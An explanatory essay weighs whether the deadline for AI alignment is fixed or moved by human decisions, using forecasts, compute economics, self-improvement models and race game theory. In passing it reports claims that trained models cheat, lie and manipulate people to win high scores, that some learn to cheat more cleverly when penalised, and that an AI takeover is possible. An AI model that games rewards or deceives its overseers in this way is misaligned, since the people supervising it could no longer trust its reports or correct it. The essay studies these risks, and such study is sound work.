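# Is the deadline for AI alignment fixed, or set by human decisions?

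## The argument that alignment has a deadline

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers who worry about very capable AI often describe this work as a race. Companies keep training stronger systems, and if one becomes strong enough to cause a catastrophe before anyone knows how to align it, the research will have come too late. The capability deadline is the moment when AI becomes that capable. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. "Short" timelines are a few years or less, and "long" ones are decades.

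Critics object that talk of a race leaves out the people who set the deadline. Investors pay for the chips, companies choose what to train, and governments choose what to permit. The critics argue that the deadline isn't fixed, because it depends on these choices, and that anyone who fears it should try to change it.

### The argument in steps

The case for a deadline usually runs like this:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems in existence at a given time, is becoming more capable and will probably go on doing so.
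2. Past some level of capability, a misaligned system could do harm that people cannot undo, for instance by taking control away from them for good.
3. Below that level developers can learn from a failure and repair it. Above it, the first serious failure may leave nobody in a position to repair anything.
4. So the methods for aligning such a system must be ready before anyone builds it.
5. Alignment research therefore has a deadline, which is the date when AI reaches the dangerous level.

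The argument starts with how AI is likely to progress. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, found that general-purpose AI had kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. The report considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI had begun to speed up AI research.

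Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself on this subject, recently made a forceful case for the later steps of the argument in a series of lectures. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he does not think anyone can rely on the available fixes yet. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even. His main advice is that the industry should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. Someone can therefore accept every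 step of the deadline argument and still think people should try to move the deadline.

Others reject the argument's steps. The magazine Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), describes the people who raise these warnings as a small world and reports that many of their premises are hotly contested. If alignment turns out to be easy, or if people can always reverse the damage, there is no deadline. The question of who sets the deadline arises only for those who think the steps are likely enough to act on.

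### The arithmetic of a deadline

Let W stand for the alignment work that remains, r for the amount that researchers complete in a year, and T for the number of years until AI reaches the dangerous level. Alignment is ready in time if

r × T ≥ W.

Suppose that six units of work remain, researchers complete one unit a year, and the deadline is four years away. At that rate, they will be two units short. If the date is fixed, they can finish in time only by raising their rate to 1.5 units a year (6 ÷ 4). If the date can move, they can also finish by taking six years at the current rate, or five years at 1.2 units a year. Raising the rate means recruiting researchers, funding them and finding better methods, and a movable date lets people substitute delay for some of that effort.

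In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher who studies the prospects of AI, complained that the people around her had hardly considered this trade. They took on enormous technical problems with enthusiasm but dismissed attempts to slow AI as absurdly ambitious. Her complaint was an early form of the charge that safety advocates treat timelines as fixed. She thought that both undertakings deserved the same standard of ambition. She used "slowing down" to mean three things: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, as a fall in funding would; shifting effort from the work that leads most directly to danger towards other work; and halting some categories of work until people can be confident that they are safe.

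Two narrower terms have since become common. A pause means temporarily halting the training or improvement of the most capable models, and pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. Either would lengthen T. Moving researchers from capability work to alignment work might do more, because it would raise r as well as lengthen T.

The sum is crude because nobody has a unit for alignment work or knows how much of it remains, and because partial progress may lower the danger. The three quantities may well also affect one another, which the sum leaves out. If alignment researchers need capable models to study, for instance, delaying those models could slow the research too. Two extra years at half the old rate would bring the total in the example to five units, still one short.

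### Three claims about the date

Economists call a quantity exogenous if it is fixed from outside the decision under consideration, as the date of a solar eclipse is, and endogenous if it is partly a result of that decision. Whether the deadline for alignment, the date of dangerous AI, is exogenous depends on who is deciding. A graduate student choosing a thesis topic can sensibly treat the date as exogenous, since her choice will not change it. The date is partly endogenous for a group of governments that controls the supply of compute (the chips, and the running time on them, that developers use to train, study and operate AI models).

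People who argue about this often run together three separate claims:

- human decisions cause the date;
- some particular actor can change it;
- changing it would help.

The date clearly results from human decisions, since someone has to raise the money, build the data centres and choose to start each training run. Even a very valuable technology can go undeveloped for years if nobody takes it up. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. No one chose 1939 as the date, but it still resulted from what people did and failed to do.

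A date can result entirely from human decisions even if no single person or company can change it. Suppose five companies will each be able to build a dangerous system in four years, and each will go ahead whatever the others do. If one withdraws, the date stays the same. All five together could move it, as could a government with authority over them all. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a real example. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how outside researchers found the company developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, in the same months that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic's decisions determine its own pace, but that pace doesn't show how much later dangerous AI would arrive if Anthropic alone stopped.

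Being able to change the date also doesn't guarantee that changing it would help. Suppose a government can add two years to the four in the example, but alignment researchers make no progress in that time because they lack the models they need for their experiments. They reach the later date with the same four units out of six. Delay could even make the outcome worse. One objection Grace collected, from the writer Scott Alexander, is that a campaign for slower AI would mostly restrain the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would build advanced AI first.

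In much of this debate, each side answers claims the other did not make. A critic who shows that investment drives AI progress has established that the deadline results from human decisions. A safety researcher who replies that no company will stop while its rivals continue is denying that a single company can change the deadline, so both may be right.

### Revised forecasts and moved dates

Saying that timelines have become shorter or longer can mean either that a forecaster has changed her mind or that the event itself will now happen at a different time. A new forecast doesn't by itself change when the event will happen, just as a doctor who corrects a due date doesn't delay the birth.

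In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 with disastrous results. By then its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, expected this to happen later. Marcus raised a serious concern that governments and investors had relied on a speculative story. But his headline, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, described a change in the forecast as if someone had delayed the event itself.

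The group's forecasts have since moved later, then earlier. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave dates for the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had, largely because the modellers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date by which Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance of an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

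A small model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 illustrates the difference between revising an estimate of the deadline and moving the deadline itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had grown dissatisfied with forecasts based on the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. They preferred to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028.

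Suppose a forecaster agrees with all of this except the starting point. She thinks uplift in August 2026 was only 1.2, the top of the range in a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (METR itself suspected that its figures were too low). Her calculation starts from 0.2, needs about 6.6 doublings and ends in roughly May 2029. The two forecasts are a year apart even though they describe the same world. If governments had restricted compute in August 2026 so severely that each doubling took ten months, however, the date itself would have moved. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the Automated Coder would then arrive in early 2030.

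The forecast date and the real date can move together. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Forecasters revised their dates when they read this. But if METR is right, Anthropic's use of its own models had already brought the real date closer before any forecaster knew. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

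### Forecasts with a condition attached

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts described what would happen or what would happen if some condition held. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasters had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. But the group admitted that they had not thought much about such slowdowns, and that some had explicitly assumed there would be none. It decided that its forecasts would from then on be conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which it considered more informative than a guess at how likely various slowdowns were.

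The gap between the two kinds of forecast can be large. Write A for the arrival of some milestone by the end of a given year. Then

P(A) = P(A | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(A | slowdown) × P(slowdown).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives A a 50% chance if nobody deliberately slows AI and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. Her unconditional forecast is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.34. She can report either 50% or 34% without contradicting herself, as long as she says whether the figure assumes no slowdown. A successful pause would not refute the 50% forecast, because that forecast applies only if nobody slows AI.

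Conditional forecasts are therefore useful to people who want the date to change, because they describe the future that a slowdown is meant to prevent. Kokotajlo both forecasts superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, and proposes a way to delay it. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an account of an October 2026 interview, reports that he sees about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029. It also describes his group's "Plan A", under which global regulation would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also has short timelines, gives a bleak reading of METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but points out that the companies could choose to stop or others could stop them.

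A forecast that assumes AI development proceeds at maximum speed, with no deliberate slowdown, still depends on human decisions. The AI Futures Project's model uses trends in compute and human research labour, and both depend on how much companies choose to spend.

### How far current forecasts differ

After the METR report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving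 before 2029.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) estimates the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody acts to slow AI, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026) is more doubtful in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He argues that the METR report concerns the automation of AI research and offers no evidence on whether automated research would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. Those who expect a rapid jump rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

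Forecast dates differ partly because forecasters build their models differently. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gets its date from eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project's model had 33. According to the note, the parameter that governs whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially could by itself shift the larger model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

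The capability deadline is different from each of these milestones. Mowshowitz separates the date when AI reaches a given capability from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before an AI outperforms every expert, if a weaker system is already dangerous enough, or some time after, if people keep the stronger system under control.

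## What determines when dangerous AI arrives

Whichever milestone turns out to mark the capability deadline, AI companies will reach it using the same few inputs. They need money to buy chips, electricity to run them, algorithms to turn that computing power into a capable model, and researchers to invent the algorithms. AI systems increasingly do some of this research. Different people control each input, and some inputs can change within three months while others take years.

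### Money, chips and electric power

Spending can change fastest. In January 2026 the four largest operators of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) planned to invest at least $640 billion over the year, and by July they had raised the total to between $720 billion and $745 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. Most of it went on chips and the sites that house them.

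The companies' own executives decide these sums, but investors can make them harder to fund. A year ago Google, Meta and Amazon together had quarterly free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, of $36.4 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it was minus $45.2 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. So Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion. Not all investors were keen. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results, though this was partly because its search business grew slowly (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

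AI developers' other source of money is their customers. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. No company could sustain that rate, but even a fraction of that growth would pay for a lot of compute.

Chip supply responds more slowly. Only a handful of firms design the most advanced chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and a new factory takes years to build. Governments can block chip exports much faster than anyone can increase the world's supply. Electric power is also slow to expand, because utilities and local authorities decide which data centres get a connection, and new power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Extra money therefore buys extra compute only after a delay. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft's suppliers delivered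 data-centre capacity late and the company cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion, though its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply.

Even so, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. Spending is growing more slowly. If chips gave 30% more computation per dollar each year (an invented figure), 84% more spending would buy about 2.4 times as much new compute. Training compute can grow faster than purchases for a while, because companies can make training runs longer and give them a larger share of the chips, but they can't do so indefinitely.

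### Algorithms, researchers and AI labour

Outsiders have the least influence over algorithms. A better method reduces the compute needed for a given result, and a company can copy it to all its chips at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate a factor of roughly 3.5 a year using a measure closer to practical ability, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

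Researchers choose which ideas to test, and their managers decide how many chips each test may use. AI companies have added staff more slowly than they have added chips. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Few people have experience training frontier models, so a company that wants many of them quickly has to hire some from its rivals.

AI labour can expand much faster, because a company can run more copies of a model whenever it has the chips. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report on its researchers' use of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In October 2026 the average researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. For each researcher, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as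 in May. These figures don't measure how much the agents' work contributes to progress.

### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker wanted to know how much later AI would reach various milestones if compute grew more slowly. They measured capability by the time horizon, Y, and started from the assumption that it depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the quality of algorithms, A:

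Y = F(A × C).

Doubling A has the same effect as doubling the compute in a training run. F can be almost any smooth function at this stage.

Their second assumption is that companies improve algorithms by running experiments, which use experimental compute, E:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Both β and λ are positive. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experimental compute therefore raises the growth rate, and better algorithms lower it, because the easy ideas have gone. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects come into balance when

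growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

A company whose experimental compute stopped growing would still find improvements, but at a dwindling rate.

The last step combines the two equations. Let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If training and experimental compute grow in step, then

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute.

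From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which, given the equation, implies that ε was constant too. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the time horizon's. With the paper's estimates (0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β), the constant of proportionality is about 0.9. This is close to OpenAI's record, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

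Researchers can test whether ε is constant. If it is, then within a family of models that share the same training methods and differ in compute, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the slope should be the same in every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families. Using 30 data points, they let each pairing of model family and benchmark start from its own level but fitted a single slope to all of them. The shared slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for those different levels (R-squared of 0.906). Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so some used their compute less efficiently than others. Correcting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

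The fit is good, but it comes from only two families. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and the gains flattened somewhat at the top of the range. They did not consider the test decisive. A straight line also supports only the model's first equation, which links compute to capability. It does not show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute as the second equation assumes.

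### How much a slowdown would move the date

To turn the model into dates, the researchers used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that projection, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. OpenAI has since raised its spending projection, so these dates are better read as an illustration of how the model behaves than as a current forecast.

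The same rule applies on a smaller scale. Suppose, for illustration, that AI now has a 16-hour time horizon that doubles every four months. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take about 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven doublings. If compute growth halved, each doubling would take eight months.

| Compute growth | Months until a 167-hour horizon | Months until a 2,000-hour horizon |
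|---|---|---|
| Continues unchanged | 13.5 | 28 |
| Halves at once | 27 | 56 |
| Halves after one year | 15 | 44 |

Halving compute growth immediately delays the one-month horizon by more than a year, but halving it a year later delays that horizon by only about six weeks, because AI has nearly reached it by then. The later slowdown still delays the one-year horizon by 16 months. The value of a late restriction on compute therefore depends on how capable AI has to be before it is dangerous, which nobody knows. The table also shows why the paper's delays are longer at 80% reliability than at 50%. AI reaches a given horizon later at 80%, so more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth slows.

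The researchers checked two of their simplifications. Adding human researchers to the second equation made little difference, since halving compute growth then cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for diminishing returns to compute mattered much more, lengthening the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

### Slowdowns that nobody chose

The slowdown in OpenAI's projection was unrelated to safety. Compute growth could slow in the same way at many companies, and Cunningham, Althoff and their co-authors name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. For example, if investors stopped buying the securities that Alphabet and Meta plan to sell, the two companies would have to build fewer data centres. Their compute would keep growing for a while as they finished sites already under construction. In the Whitfill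 model, progress would then slow in proportion, just as it would if a government had ordered the cut.

An accidental slowdown is harder to use, though, because nobody can predict how long it will last, and it may end as soon as investors regain confidence. It may also reduce funding for alignment research, much of which comes from the same companies. In the earlier example, a slump that added two years but cut the researchers' output by a third would still leave them with four units out of six.

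There is little sign of such a slump so far. After the fall in share prices, the four big companies still planned to spend another $232 billion before the end of 2026. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027, compared with $88.1 billion of investment in 2026. Microsoft's late deliveries are an example of a delay that nobody chose, but the $5 billion involved is under 1% of what the four companies expect to spend this year.

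### Faster progress without more chips

The main objection to the Whitfill model is that it rules out a feedback loop in software. In its second equation, only experimental compute improves algorithms, so extra research labour, human or machine, has no effect on them. But recursive self-improvement might speed up progress even on a fixed stock of chips, as better algorithms produce AI that finds still better ones. The paper states that its forecasts hold only as long as this doesn't happen.

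Whitfill is also one of the economists who worked with Cunningham and Althoff on the conditions for such a loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In simplified notation, three of them matter:

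- d is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further discoveries, which is below 1 if ideas get harder to find;
- p is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities;
- q is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of discoveries.

Acceleration sustains itself if

d + p × q > 1.

With invented values of 0.4 for d, 0.5 for p and 0.8 for q, the sum d + pq is 0.8. Algorithms keep improving, but their growth rate falls unless someone adds people or chips. If AI becomes a better researcher and q rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up even without more people or chips. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the automated researchers improved.

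In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared this condition with the available data and found that the loop was not yet strong enough. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the gain at 9% per point for the period since coding agents launched. They stressed that the data and the model were very uncertain, and that the gain per point had been rising.

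The loop could also weaken after it starts. Experiments and the AI systems that run them both need chips. If agents can't judge which ideas are worth testing, people will have to, and they will become the bottleneck. Training data may also run short. Each of these constraints would lower p or q as the other inputs grew, so a burst of acceleration could fade.

### How much AI speeds up AI research already

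METR's investigation of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence that a loop has begun. The Indian Express reports that METR found the company's benchmark scores were rising almost twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that part of METR's reasoning was that hiring, new data or a single research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

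METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But the investigators admitted, in a passage thezvi quotes, that their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more information. A separate document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

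The headline figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the investigators did the analysis. When they included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which made later improvement look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

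Anthropic's leaders broadly accept the finding. Amodei (2026) had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In a reply that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also pointed out that METR didn't think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

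The companies' other figures deserve more caution. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If the research as a whole had sped up that much, the company's models would probably be improving much more than twice as fast. METR (2026), in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people are bad at judging their own speed-up. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also regularly tests how much each new model can speed up training code, which is a more concrete measure. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025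 to about 52 times in April 2026, but these figures also come from Anthropic and no outsider has audited them.

Agents do much worse when they have to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could discover a new training method as good as one that people had recently published. The agents had never seen the paper on the human method, which lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement the human method gave. The test covers a single invention so far, and an agent might do better on another.

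OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between routine and inventive work. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, though OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks its researchers choose to delegate. Without help, the agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who handled pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea. For its successor in November, some of them said ideas had emerged in conversation with the company's coding agent, Infobae reports. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

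Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023, and traced this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models made a one-time jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR also believed that causes other than AI doing research played a large part in the start of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

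The evidence makes it likely that AI is usefully speeding up research at the leading companies, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration can sustain itself. A company whose agents take over most of its coding may double its pace once and then get no faster, because agents still do other parts of research badly. To know whether the acceleration is sustaining itself, outsiders would need to see whether each new generation of models speeds up research more than the last one did. METR's data cover about a year of faster progress, and Anthropic has withheld much of what the investigators saw. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise says that the future pace is uncertain and could slow down as well as speed up.

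### What a strong loop would do to control through compute

If the Whitfill model is right, whoever controls the growth of compute also controls the pace of AI progress. Chips would then be an attractive target for regulation, because they are physical goods from a few suppliers. A strong feedback loop in which AI improves AI software would weaken this control.

Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, in line with the estimates above. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows about 16-fold a year, or four doublings, of which chips provide 2.2 and algorithms 1.8. If governments stop all growth in compute, progress in the Whitfill model immediately loses the 2.2 doublings from chips, then gradually loses the rest because compute for experiments has also stopped growing. With a strong loop, algorithms would improve faster and faster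 on the existing chips. Once algorithms alone provided four doublings a year, AI would again advance at its old pace.

Anthropic's experience gives this some support, since its progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. But the company was still adding compute throughout, so its record can't show what would have happened if the supply had stopped growing. Those who think a limit on chips would slow AI for many years and those who think its effect would soon fade disagree mainly about how much progress would continue without more compute. Cunningham and his colleagues list experimental compute among the possible bottlenecks, and if experiments need ever more chips, a freeze on the chip supply will stall the loop.

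Even a strong loop would need chips to run on. OpenAI's researchers can use 5.7 days of agent labour a day only because the company gives those agents computing time, so an authority that could limit such use could still slow the research. But it would have to supervise what companies do with chips they already own, which is much harder than counting new ones at a border. It would also have less time to act, because a company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it.

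## Whether competition leaves anyone free to slow down

A company with enough chips to train a dangerous AI system could decide not to, and its government could forbid the training. But as in the earlier example of five companies, a developer that holds back alone delays dangerous AI little, if at all, and falls behind its competitors. Every developer can reason this way, so each has good reason to treat the deadline as fixed.

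This is the strongest argument for treating the deadline as fixed. People often support it with the broader claim that technologies arrive regardless of what anyone wants.

### Whether technologies arrive regardless

The best-known form of this claim is the "Technological Completion Conjecture", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectured that as long as scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if nobody works on a capability directly, he argued, better instruments and wider knowledge make it easier to reach, until it takes very little effort.

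The conjecture leaves the timing open. Bostrom accepts that people might reach a capability sooner by funding one line of research rather than another, and that the Industrial Revolution might have happened at a different time and place if history were re-run. Someone can therefore accept the conjecture and still think governments could delay dangerous AI by 30 years. The conjecture conflicts with the hope that nobody will ever build such a system, but not with the goal of finishing alignment research first.

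The deadline can be fixed only if some force penalizes delay. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition does this, and calls the mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Societies can choose their technologies freely, but some choices make them richer or stronger in war. Societies that make those choices can outsell or conquer those that don't, or frighten them into copying. In the long run, the societies that survive are mostly those that adopted the competitive technologies, whether or not their members liked them. Bertram's earlier *International Competition in Historical Materialism* similarly argued that more advanced technology improves the chances that states and cultures survive conflict.

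Dafoe adds that competition constrains choice most tightly across many societies over long periods, and less tightly in a single place over a few years. The dispute about AI concerns a few years, a handful of companies and two main governments. Selection over centuries is therefore weak evidence about whether those companies and governments could move a deadline from 2029 to 2034.

History also provides some evidence against the determinists. The essay *No True Scotland* collects premodern cases of societies taking surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that they had more options than people tend to assume. It acknowledges doubts about how much these cases reveal about the modern era. AI companies that copy one another within months have much less room to diverge than societies that barely knew of each other.

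### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race in which competition can affect safety without changing when powerful AI arrives. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

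A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

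s = μ/(e × n),

with s capped at 1. If μ is 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) each choose s = 0.5, and a disaster is as likely as not. Five such teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. If the two enemies halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

The researchers were surprised to find that the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if the two enemies know each other's capabilities. A leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

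The model assumes that somebody will build the AI and that no team can stop or wait, so it cannot show whether competition fixes the date. In the model, rivalry reduces the safety work done before the deadline. The danger also depends on things people can change, such as whether teams merge and how hostile they are to each other.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose either to race or to hold back. Winning is worth 1, sharing the technology 0.5, and losing 0. If either developer races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and leaves both with 0. The table shows a developer's expected payoff from each choice.

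| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5 | 0 |
| Race | 1 − p | 0.5 × (1 − p) |

Against a rival that holds back, racing is better only if 1 − p is greater than 0.5, so p must be below 0.5. Suppose p is 0.2. Racing then yields 0.8 against a restrained rival and 0.4 against a racing one, so it is the better choice either way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 0.4 each, although each would get 0.5 if both held back.

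If p is 0.6, a developer that races against a restrained rival has an expected value of 0.4, less than the 0.5 it has when both hold back. Neither therefore gains by being the first to race, even if no treaty would punish it. But if the rival is already racing, holding back yields nothing and racing yields 0.2. Mutual racing is therefore also stable, and the developers need to trust each other to avoid it.

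The table also shows how much trust they need. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 0.5 × q and racing is worth 0.5 × (1 − p) × (1 + q). Holding back is better if

q > (1 − p)/p.

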